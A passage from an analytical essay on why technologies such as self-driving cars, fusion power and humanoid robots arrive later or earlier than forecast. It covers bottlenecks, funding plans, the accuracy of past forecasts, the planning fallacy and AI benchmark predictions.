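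By October 2010, Google's test cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person behind the wheel who occasionally took over. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Some families near Phoenix did ride in them in 2017, but with an employee in the driver's seat. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none carrying the public by the end of 2020. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reported its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, more than twelve years after Google's test cars had reached 140,000 miles (Waymo, 2023).

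A hypothetical car shows why the last stage could take so long. If the car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, it has a 99% chance of completing a ten-mile demonstration ride without one. If one mistake in a hundred seriously injures somebody, the car causes a serious-injury crash every 100,000 miles. Human drivers in the places where Waymo operates have one about every 4.8 million miles, according to the benchmark on Waymo's safety page, so the car's rate is nearly 50 times theirs. If its engineers halve the rate of mistakes every year, they will need almost six years to match human drivers and about ten to match Waymo's record in 2026, though passengers would hardly notice the improvement in any of those years.

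Rare failures are also slow to measure. A car as dangerous as an average human driver would have an 81% chance of completing a million miles without a serious-injury crash. To be 95% confident that its car is safer than that, a company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. With a few dozen test cars, driving that far would take years, so testing the weak link adds a long step to the critical path.

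Once Waymo's cars were reliable enough, the service grew quickly. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In 2026 the service had about 3,000 vehicles in ten cities (The Verge Today, 2026). The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's update on its first 170 million miles, so it covers those 14 million miles in less than a month.

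Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number the company would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas. The expected numbers are calculated from the company's percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
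| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 |

These are very good results, although they come from the company itself. Waymo adjusts the comparison for where in each city its cars drive most, and for the many minor-injury crashes that people never report to the police. It doesn't adjust for underreporting of crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look better than they are. But Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the benchmark leaves out freeways. So we can't tell from the data how the cars would do on an unmapped country road in winter. Three serious crashes is a small number, and deaths are too rare for a precise comparison.

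The history fits the weakest-link argument well, but it isn't a perfect test, because Waymo also had to map cities, get permits and pay for expensive vehicles, and a more reckless company might have started earlier. Driverless cars show that engineers can fix a weak link of this kind and that sales can grow fast once they do, though a service in ten cities is still far from wide use.

### Naming the weak link in advance

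A weak link is easier to identify after a failure than before it, though people sometimes manage to do so in advance. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that the O-rings might not seal in the cold. But a shuttle has thousands of components, and engineers worry about many that never fail.

The claim that a machine has a weak link also predicts nothing, because every machine has a worst part. To make the claim useful, a forecaster has to name the part and say how much better the whole machine would be if that part were good. There are a few ways to work out both in advance.

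The most direct test is to replace the suspected part with one known to be good. A person who operates a robot by remote control replaces its software but not its hands. If the person can do a job with the robot and the software can't, the software is the weaker link for that job. If even the person can't do it, the hardware is at fault. Engineers could run many more tests like this, since they already collect much of their training data by teleoperation.

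For products already on the market, prices can help identify the bottleneck. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that bottlenecks are scarce and therefore earn high returns. The constant-elasticity formula also implies that an input's share of costs falls as it becomes plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.5, an input that starts at half of all costs and becomes a hundred times as abundant ends up at only 1%. Jones sees this pattern in computers, which are everywhere but have become cheap so quickly that they still account for less than 5% of economic output. Prices are much less help with fusion, because components such as a working tritium blanket have no market price.

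Engineers can also chart which components affect which others and calculate d* from the chart. McNerney and colleagues warn that the result depends on how finely the chart divides the machine. A chart of whole systems will generally give a different d* from a chart of individual parts. And a chart can't include a part nobody knows is needed, which was Spitzer's problem.

Once a machine is running, its failures can show which weakness will matter next. Waymo's cars have had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 the company would expect from human drivers, but they have only halved collisions between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. These front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars have had, compared with about one in six of those expected from human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of these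 collisions a person may have driven into the back of a Waymo, which better software can do only so much to prevent.

Fusion researchers have no failure data from a power plant, and robot makers have only a little from real workplaces, but both can still state in advance how good a part has to be. Musk's claim that the hand is the main hardware problem with Optimus would be easy to test if he added a number, such as 2,000 hours of factory work without a repair. If Tesla built a hand that good and the robot still couldn't do the job, the hand wasn't the only thing limiting it.

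## The opposing argument: money and alternative routes can remove a bottleneck

The critical-path and weakest-link arguments both assume a fixed list of steps or parts. But a government can pay to start more steps at the same time, and an inventor can find a design that doesn't need the troublesome part. People who make this argument think fusion and humanoid robots are late because nobody spent enough money or tried enough approaches.

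### The 1976 fusion plan

The money argument rests largely on one document, the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). The agency ran American fusion research at the time. Its planners drew up five programmes, called Logics, rather than give a single date for fusion power, because the pace depended partly on funding, which others would decide. They gave dates for a demonstration reactor under four of the five.

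| Programme | Pace | Cost from 1978 to the demonstration reactor, in 1978 dollars | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Steady research | No total | No date |
| Logic II | New projects wait until there is money | $16.2 billion | 2005 |
| Logic III | Many problems tackled at once | $15.5 billion | 1998 |
| Logic IV | Money only a secondary limit | $14.8 billion | 1993 |
| Logic V | Every reasonable request granted immediately | $20.1 billion | 1990 |

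The planners warned that a practical fusion system "might never be built" at the pace of Logic I. IFP notes that people now often call Logic I "fusion never".

Going faster hardly changes the total cost until the last row. Logic IV costs less than Logic II because it finishes twelve years sooner, which avoids twelve years of staff and running costs. Logic V finishes another three years sooner but costs $5.4 billion more.

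The planners worked out Logic III in the most detail. In that plan, TFTR, the big tokamak at Princeton, would start in 1981, followed by a larger machine in 1985, an experimental plant producing net electricity in 1991, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. They also wanted a separate reactor ready in 1988 for testing materials and engineering.

### What Congress paid

The government chose a slower and cheaper pace than Logic III, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a Congressional Research Service history. The table compares the annual budgets Rowberg lists with those of two of the Logics, in millions of 1978 dollars.

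| Fiscal years | Actual budget | Logic II | Logic III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–84 | 2,180 | 2,510 | 4,130 |
| 1985–98 | 2,360 | 8,440 | 11,380 |
| Total | 4,540 | 10,950 | 15,510 |

By 1998, when a reactor was due under Logic III, fusion had received 29% of the money that plan required. Most of the shortfall came after 1984. Until then Congress paid nearly 90% of what Logic II required, and in 1978 and 1979 it paid slightly more than that. Funding fell behind just as the next big machine was due. Logic II budgeted $400 million for one, starting in 1984, but the United States never built it.

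Adjusted for inflation, the fusion budget peaked in 1977, the year after the plan came out. In 1979 the Department of Energy still told Congress that it could have a demonstration reactor by 1995 or 2000 for about $12 billion. Rowberg reports that by 1984 its officials were speaking of 40 to 50 years.

So the dates in the plan were conditional, and the government did not meet the condition. A physics blog post, *What's the deal with fusion power?* (2016), concludes that lack of investment "prevented those 20 years from counting down". Paz-Soldan similarly blames twenty years of stagnation on the fact that "nobody was investing enough to solve all the necessary problems". (He directs a fusion research centre, so he would benefit if people agreed with him.)

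### Whether the money would have been enough

The blog post goes further and says of the 1976 planners, "Their prediction was correct." That is too generous, because only the prediction for low funding has been tested. It came true, since there is still no reactor, but there would also be no reactor if fusion were too hard to achieve with any of the five budgets.

The planners' dates depended on physics results as well as money. At the funding level of Logic III, good results would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995, while disappointing ones would delay it to 2005. If the results were poor, the planners would have to reassess the tokamak, and they gave no date.

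Their schedule was also very tight. To finish the demonstration reactor by 1998, they had to choose TFTR's successor in 1979, two years before TFTR was due to run. Waiting until 1983 would have delayed the reactor to 2004. TFTR fell short of breakeven, and the confinement improvements of 1982 and 1986 would have come too late for the design of a machine chosen in 1979.

From 1980 to 1986, the United States spent about $2.9 billion on fusion, and Japan and the European Community together spent about $4.0 billion, according to *Data for Figures*, an appendix from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). After a rough adjustment for inflation, the three together spent about as much in those years as Logic III required from the United States alone. Much of the money went into TFTR, JET and JT-60, which still fell short of breakeven. One coordinated programme might have used the money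 better, but the comparison weakens the claim that fusion researchers in the early 1980s were badly short of money.

In 1980, a fusion budget could not buy some of the technology that fusion needed. IFP credits much of the recent progress to better superconductors, lasers and microprocessors, and says that Helion's machine would not work without modern chips to fire its magnets at the right moment. Most of these improvements came from other fields.

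The money argument is most convincing for the materials tests. Engineers knew in 1976 that they needed a strong source of fusion neutrons, and planners had estimated that a test reactor would cost $500 million. Europe's facility near Granada, which is meant to do part of that job, is still at the site-preparation stage. With a bigger budget, engineers would probably have learned decades ago which wall materials survive the neutrons, though the money could hardly have guaranteed a power plant by 1998.

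Merriman's MIT thesis, *Examination of the United States domestic fusion program* (2015), compares the forecasts with the budgets and attributes the delay to both technical and economic setbacks. That seems right. Technical problems caused more of the delay before the mid-1980s, and lack of money caused more of it afterwards.

### Only one way has to work

Money can also pay for several approaches to the same problem. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists underestimate how much this helps. They typically conclude that a technology won't arrive because one step in a design is very difficult, but they would have to rule out every design to show that. Engineers may be able to replace the difficult step, approximate it, use brute force or redefine the problem so that the step isn't needed.

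Flight is his clearest example. A prediction that the Wright brothers' machine would never fly like a bird would have been right, but people also fly with hot air, helicopters, jets and rockets. In computing, engineers had good physical reasons to expect that vacuum tubes would soon stop shrinking, but computers kept improving because transistors replaced them. A steady trend may therefore consist of several technologies, each of which levels off as the next takes over.

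He also cites the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, whose managers could afford to pursue several uncertain methods. The Manhattan Project is a good example, since it built plants for three ways of enriching uranium and reactors to make plutonium, and both the uranium and plutonium bombs worked. It also combined the uranium processes, which shows that methods that fall short separately can sometimes succeed together.

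Apollo is a weaker example. NASA studied several ways of getting to the Moon, including a giant rocket that would land directly and two schemes for joining spacecraft in orbit. But it chose one in 1962 and built the lunar spacecraft for it.

Branwen allows two exceptions. A law of physics can rule out every route at once, and some technologies depend on a step that people can probably do in only one way. He illustrates the second exception by comparing two ways to produce heavily optimized human genomes. Iterated embryo selection would breed many generations in the laboratory by repeatedly turning stem cells into eggs and sperm, and probably only one procedure for making that conversion is effective. Genome synthesis would build the DNA from scratch, and several competing methods exist for doing so. Embryo selection had a considerable head start, but he bets on synthesis because its developers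 can switch methods when they get stuck.

His examples are nearly all successes, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often alternative routes run out. But both sides can work together to find out how many routes each step has, which is the question his second exception raises.

### Steps and routes in one formula

Suppose a technology needs m steps, and engineers can try k routes for each step. Each route has a chance p of working, independently of the others. A step fails only if all its routes fail, which has a probability of (1 − p)^k. The technology needs every step to succeed, so its chance is

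success = (1 − (1 − p)^k)^m

The table uses five steps and a 30% chance for each route.

| Routes per step | All routes independent | One of the five steps has only one route | Routes to the same step share an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 40% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 87% | 27% | 3% |

In the first column of results, the pessimist and the optimist could agree on each route's chance of success and still disagree completely about whether the technology will work. It will almost certainly fail if each step has only one route, but will probably work if each has ten.

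The next column shows the effect of a single bottleneck. When one step has only one route, the overall chance cannot exceed 30%, however many routes the other steps have. Money is then best spent on the bottleneck. If the other four steps have five routes each, adding a second route to the bottleneck raises the overall chance from 14% to 24%. Adding a sixth route to each of the other steps raises it only to 18%, even though that means paying for four new routes instead of one.

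The last column drops the assumption of independence. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but there is an even chance that a common obstacle blocks every route to a step. Without that obstacle, each route has a 60% chance. Going from one route to three still helps a lot, but further routes add almost nothing. A forecaster who counts ten routes without asking whether they could all fail for the same reason may overestimate the chance of completing every step by a factor of nearly thirty.

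Alternative routes also save time, because a step is finished as soon as its fastest route is. This works against merge bias. In the earlier example, a machine with five independent ten-year subsystems had a median completion time of 17.6 years. If each subsystem has five independent teams trying different routes, and every route eventually works, the median falls to 8.1 years, but the project has to pay 25 teams instead of five.

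### Fusion: many ways to hold a plasma

Fusion researchers have always had several ways to confine a plasma. In the 1950s, the main ones outside the Soviet Union were the pinch, which ZETA used; the stellarator, which uses external coils; and the magnetic mirror, a straight tube with stronger fields at the ends. James Tuck doubted that the pinch machine he built at Los Alamos would work, and called it the Perhapsatron.

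All of these routes ran into unstable plasma, so they were far from independent. But one more route, the tokamak, then did much better. The early history of confinement therefore supports both sides.

In the early 1960s, Congress twice told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the research, to choose among its five approaches. According to Rowberg, the commission replied that it was too early. The 1976 planners also wanted to keep several approaches going, and Logic III included a possible mirror reactor in 2004 and a third type in 2007. Machines for the alternatives to the tokamak accounted for a quarter of the budget in Logic V, compared with 13% in Logic III, so some of the extra money would have paid for more routes.

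Companies have since begun pursuing a variety of approaches again. IFP counted 43 fusion companies in 2023, pursuing ten main strategies. If each strategy independently had a 30% chance of confining a plasma well enough, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would succeed. Shared obstacles lower that probability, but confinement now seems to have more than one possible route.

The later steps have fewer alternative routes. The planners at the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration listed 21 areas of work for all types of fusion reactor. Four were mainly physics, and the rest were engineering and technology, including materials, the blanket and the handling of tritium. Tokamaks, stellarators and laser plants that burn deuterium and tritium all produce the same fast neutrons and have to make their own tritium. Trying many ways to hold the plasma therefore doesn't get around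 these engineering problems.

There is more than one way to complete these steps. A blanket can contain solid or liquid lithium compounds, and some designers want to protect the wall with a layer of flowing liquid metal. But most of these ideas need testing under the same kind of neutron bombardment, so they have to wait for a machine that can produce it.

#### The price of avoiding tritium and neutrons

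A reactor that burns a different fuel could avoid most of the problem. Burning deuterium alone would remove the need to breed tritium from lithium and would produce fewer high-energy neutrons. Fuels that include boron or lithium could produce almost no neutrons.

The alternative fuels require a much better plasma. According to the 1976 planners, each needed at least ten times the product of density and confinement time that deuterium-tritium fuel needs, and at least five times the temperature. That raises the required triple product, which is density times confinement time times temperature, at least fiftyfold. The planners concluded that the first reactors would have to use deuterium and tritium, and left the other fuels as a long-term goal.

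Helion has chosen this route anyway, using a mixture of deuterium and helium-3. This fuel would still produce some neutrons and tritium, because deuterium nuclei also fuse with one another. The company has exchanged a hard materials problem for a hard plasma problem, which is worthwhile only if it can recover energy from each pulse as efficiently as it claims.

Engineers could also change the goal. The planners mentioned hybrid plants, in which neutrons from fusion split heavy atoms in a surrounding layer. Fission would supply much of the energy, so the plasma wouldn't have to perform as well. But a hybrid would bring back the radioactive waste and weapons risks that people want fusion to avoid.

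### Robots that don't need to be human-shaped

Robot makers have many ways to get a job done without building a humanoid. A warehouse robot can have wheels, a factory robot can be one arm bolted to the floor, and a dishwasher cleans plates without hands. The Sawyer robot's factory job didn't require legs, and Physical Intelligence's robots tidy homes with wheels and grippers.

This makes it easier to predict that machines will do a job than which machine will do it. Suppose one person forecasts that robots will handle half of all warehouse goods by some date, and another forecasts that humanoids will. Any kind of robot can fulfill the first forecast, but the second will fail if other kinds do too much of the work. When engineers find an easier route to the same goal, the technology they bypassed may arrive later or never.

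The same is true of fusion. People want it mainly for clean and reliable electricity, and Rowberg noted in 2000 that advances in solar power or fission could make fusion unnecessary. Solar modules have since become far cheaper, which helps anyone who wants clean electricity but makes it harder for fusion companies to find customers.

There are fewer alternative routes to a general-purpose household robot, because a separate machine for every chore would take up too much space. The robot probably needs a versatile hand, though not necessarily legs. Engineers are trying both soft and rigid hands, but these may share obstacles, since both have to survive constant wear and both lack recorded touch data to learn from. Two-fingered grippers avoid some of the difficulty but can't do tasks that need more fingers.

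### Private money as a partial test

Companies are now spending heavily on both fusion and humanoid robots, which provides a rough test of the argument that money can remove a bottleneck. Private investors had put roughly $7 billion into fusion by 2024, according to a chart accompanying Paz-Soldan's essay, and they have added billions more since. If lack of money was the main obstacle, fusion should now start to meet its forecast dates.

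This test is imperfect. Logic III would have cost about $38 billion in 2000 dollars, more than five times the private funding total up to 2024, so a company that fails could still say it needed more money. Success for SPARC would not prove the 1976 planners right either, because they did not have its magnets.

Private money has also gone much more to some routes and steps than to others. By 2023, two companies, Commonwealth Fusion Systems and TAE Technologies, had received over half of it. Investors have reason to prefer a record-breaking plasma to years of materials tests, because the test results would help every competitor. If tritium and materials are the steps with the fewest routes, governments may have to pay for much of that work.

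More money for confinement, whoever pays, won't solve the engineering problems that remain once the science works. Rowberg expected those problems to be about as difficult as the science itself. A well-funded programme for blankets and wall materials, whose managers announce target dates in advance, would be a better test of the money argument.

Humanoids are a stricter test, because new machines take months to build rather than decades. Tesla can fund its robot from its large car business, investors value Figure highly, and dozens of other companies are building rival designs. If robot hands still wear out too quickly in five years, it will be hard to blame a lack of money or of alternative approaches.

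## How often technology forecasts are late, and why forecasters err

Fusion and humanoid robots are a biased sample because people write about them for being late. To learn whether long delays are normal, a researcher has to collect forecasts without knowing how they turned out, then score every one. The few people who have tried this report success rates from 14% to 76%, and much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

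### What the researchers counted

The best-known list of forecasts dates from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, named a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45 got a good average rating. The forecasts of business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes did well, while those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did badly.

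Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money "give or take a factor of five". In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) points out that five-to-one odds mean a probability of 83%. If Kahn and Wiener considered their main hundred innovations more likely than that, they expected at least 83 to come true.

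Other researchers judged forecasts by different rules. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, and Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast period in either direction. By that rule, a 1955 forecast of fusion power in twenty years would have been right if a plant had opened between 1969 and 1981. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, asked ten senior US Army scientists whether weapons and equipment forecast in the 1990s would at least be built and tested by 2020. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, studied the earliest forecasts.

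| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American forecasts of 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast for 2000 | A good average mark | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 37% |
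| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | Ready by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The Army rate is high, but it counts a device that arrived fifteen years early as a full success. Kott and Perconti also left out forecasts that were too vague to judge, and they didn't measure how close to ready each technology already was in the 1990s. The table doesn't show whether distant forecasts are worse than near ones. Mullins worked on both studies that used the 30% rule, and in the later one she found no significant difference between forecasts for ten years ahead and for more than twenty.

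Fye and colleagues and Mullins both concluded that forecasters are as likely to be too pessimistic about a date as too optimistic. If so, lateness would be a matter of luck. But the conclusion covers only events that happened. Of the 423 forecasts on all subjects in Mullins's main analysis, 236 had come true by the time she checked, and her timing figures leave out the other 187. She had already dropped twelve more as outliers, apparently because their events came over 23 years late. If half of the 236 came early, that makes about 118 early events against more than 300 that were late or missing. (Some of the missing ones predicted that a situation would stay the same, so "late" is the wrong word for them.)

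The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend a good deal on its subject. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy scores of 0.87 for technologies that collect and process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Albright thinks the computer forecasts did well because computers had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters only had to extend the trend.

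On this evidence, fusion is one of the technologies that people forecast badly, though probably few other forecasts have been so wrong for so long. Humanoid robots fit the pattern less well, because Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about autonomous and robotic machines were more accurate than most. Humanoids may therefore have fallen further behind their forecasts than other robots have.

### Famous futurists, scored kindly and harshly

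Scoring individual futurists leaves even more room for judgement. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) had a research firm search the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Of their predictions for at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky judges this mediocre but far from hopeless. He had a stake in the result, since he was defending long-range AI forecasts against people who think such forecasting is impossible.

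A harsher critic took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, scored their predictions exactly as written and gave the best of them 10%. He also objected that Karnofsky's percentages left out the scorers' middle category, which held ambiguous cases and near misses. If a futurist has 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, dropping the near misses gives a score of 50%, while counting them as misses gives 40%. The critic also found hits that were almost certain to come true, such as a prediction that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent.

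The strict score is better for deciding whether to rely on a futurist's exact wording, and the lenient score is better for judging whether he foresaw the general direction. Karnofsky admits that neither score has a proper baseline, because nobody recorded what an ordinary well-informed person would have predicted in 1964.

Ray Kurzweil's record is disputed in the same way. Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise forecasts of a singularity, extends exponential trends, chiefly in computing, and has claimed that 127 of 147 predictions were correct or nearly so. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers marked 172 statements about 2009 from his 1999 book, and their verdicts split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong then recruited 34 people for *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* to mark 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. They rated 12% true and 52% false,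 with the rest in between.

These are percentages of all 3,078 marks, so they can't be used to work out how many statements were true. The harsher critic averaged the marks for each statement, and only three of the 105 came out as "true". But averaging pulls results toward the middle of the scale, and only 32 statements came out as "false" by the same method. That is 30% of statements, compared with 52% of marks. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued that assessors who misread an unclear prediction will usually mark it wrong, because most random statements about the future are false.

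Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were considerably less accurate than his predictions for 2009, however they are counted. He relied on the kind of trend that Albright credits for the accuracy of the forecasts made about computers in 1967. It is probably easier to predict how powerful computers will be than what people will do with them.

### Planning from the inside

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own work will take. Kahneman saw it in a group he belonged to, which was writing a school course on decision-making and expected to finish in one and a half to two and a half years. The group's expert on school courses had made an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's. When Kahneman then asked him how long comparable groups had taken, he said that about 40% had never finished and the others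 had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's group took eight years.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual completion times for 37 psychology students finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took more than 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they predicted, and just over half missed even their worst-case date.

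Later experiments in the same paper suggest why. Students who thought aloud while estimating mostly described the steps ahead of them and rarely mentioned past work. When they did remember a delay, they tended to explain it as a one-off. People who estimated somebody else's finishing date did not show the same optimism. The optimism disappeared when students had to recall how long earlier assignments had taken and explain what that implied for the new one.

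In reference-class forecasting, a planner chooses a set of similar past projects (the reference class), looks at how far their results differed from their estimates, and corrects the new estimate accordingly. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish expert on large projects, helped the British government introduce the method in 2004. He calculated from the record of earlier railways that a planner should add 40% to the estimated cost of a new railway to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance.

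In 2002, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues reported that almost nine in ten of the 258 transport projects they studied had cost more than estimated, and that the average overrun was 28%. His later book with Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), draws on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, of which 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule.

The book also gives average cost overruns by type of project, including 1% for solar power and 120% for nuclear power. People who plan solar farms presumably have the same biases as people who plan reactors, so psychology can't explain a difference that large. Flyvbjerg and Gardner say solar overruns are low because solar farms consist of many small identical units. Tang and colleagues used much the same traits to predict that fusion plants will get cheaper slowly.

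Nearly all these projects used technology that already worked. For a new technology, the choice of reference class can determine the forecast. A forecaster who treats fusion as another kind of nuclear plant might double the developers' budget, while a forecaster who compares it with other energy sources that had still sold no energy after seventy years might not expect fusion power to arrive at all.

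### Dates that attract money

Flyvbjerg doubts that honest optimism is the main reason forecasts for public works are wrong. The cost estimates in his transport data had not improved in seventy years, and he argues that honest planners would have learned from their mistakes. He and his colleagues concluded in 2002 that planners were misleading the public to get projects approved. That may well be true of many railways, but the argument isn't conclusive, because Buehler's students hadn't learned from experience either, and they had no reason to deceive anyone.

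Funding can favor forecasts that are too early, even when nobody is lying or especially optimistic. Suppose ten teams make estimates with random errors, and an investor backs the team with the earliest date. That team will often be one that underestimated badly. The public then hears mostly from teams chosen this way.

Founders in fusion and robotics have an incentive to promise early dates, because one who promises a product in 2050 will lose investors to one who promises it in 2030, and founders rarely suffer much for missing a date. Sceptics can have incentives too. Brooks, for example, has a commercial interest in wheeled warehouse robots.

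The planning fallacy and forecasters' incentives explain why a forecast was wrong, but not why the technology took so long. If Spitzer had been perfectly calibrated, he would have forecast a later date for his reactor, but he still would not have had a reactor. A structural bottleneck, meaning a long critical path or a weak link, delays the technology itself. A researcher could try to tell these explanations apart by looking at which forecasters get the date wrong.

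| Explanation | Who gets the date wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | People doing the work, in private as well as in public | Comparing the plan with finished projects |
| Incentives | People who gain from an early date, and more in public than in private | A penalty for missing the date |
| Structural bottleneck | Anyone who doesn't know about the slow step, including neutral outsiders | A fuller list of steps corrects the date, but only work on the slow step brings the machine forward |

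Fusion has examples of all of these. Helion's changes of wording look like the result of incentives, and ITER's early schedules look like ordinary planning errors. Bhabha's 1955 forecast is different because he was not promising to finish a reactor of his own. He seems not to have known how hard it would be to confine a plasma, and no one else knew at the time either.

### Technologies that came early

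In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right that the method he knew, firing particles at nuclei, used far more energy than it released, but he missed a method that nobody had found yet. At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei, so the process can sustain itself. Using this chain reaction, a team in Chicago started up the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

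Official forecasters made the same mistake about solar power, with less excuse, because they could have seen that prices were falling. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published a scenario in which global solar capacity would reach 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The agency says its scenarios show what would follow from governments' policies and are not predictions, but it kept publishing scenarios that turned out too low.

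*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* adds mobile phones and, before them, computers, whose success surprised even some of their makers. In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) found that American manufacturers adopted the internet in the 1990s far faster than forecasters had expected.

Studies of published forecasts can miss such cases, because if nobody predicted a technology, there is no forecast to score and its arrival doesn't count as an error. Kott and Perconti call this a more profound limitation than any of their other problems with scoring. Omitting these technologies probably makes technological progress look slower than it is.

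### Forecasts of AI

AI researchers have predicted advances both too early and too late, as the table shows. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky were founders of the field, and Rémi Coulom wrote one of the best Go programs of his time. The 2022 forecasts come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting. The superforecasters in the tournament had excellent records in earlier contests.

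| Forecaster and year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will do any work a man can do within twenty years | Not yet |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of artificial intelligence will be largely solved within a generation | Not by the 1990s |
| Coulom, 2014 | A program will beat top Go players in perhaps ten years | March 2016 |
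| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | July 2025 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | July 2025 |

More recently, progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was also faster than expected. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao said some of the hardest would probably resist AI for "several years at least". Epoch later added an even harder set, Tier 4. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had since corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

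The optimists in these examples mostly predicted broad abilities, while the pessimists predicted results on particular tests. A test has fixed rules and a clear score, so developers can tell quickly whether a change helped. "Any work a man can do" has no such rules or score, and it includes manual work. Chess is an exception, a narrow test that took almost four times as long as Simon and Newell had expected.

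In a 2012 study, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. People similarly joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. But a forecast made in 2010 for 2035 hasn't failed yet, so the collection is better evidence of a suspicious pattern in the dates forecasters choose than of how often they are wrong.

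Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, which people often quote as proof that expertise is useless in forecasting AI. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, however, the comparison was probably between predictions that relied on unexplained expert opinion and all the others. Several people, including Brooks and Kurzweil, were in both groups, so the similarity is unsurprising. Wise did find that technical expertise made little difference in the older American forecasts, but those were about other technologies.

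Recent expert forecasts of AI progress may be too conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) it says that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But experts who are too pessimistic about benchmark scores could still be too optimistic about transformative AI.

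### What separates early from late

The technologies that beat their forecasts tend to be ones that engineers could build, test and improve many times a year, such as solar modules and computer programs. Engineers can't do this with fusion reactors. The technologies that arrived early also tend to have followed a measured trend for years, so a forecaster could have got the date about right by extending it. The late ones more often required a step that nobody yet knew how to take.

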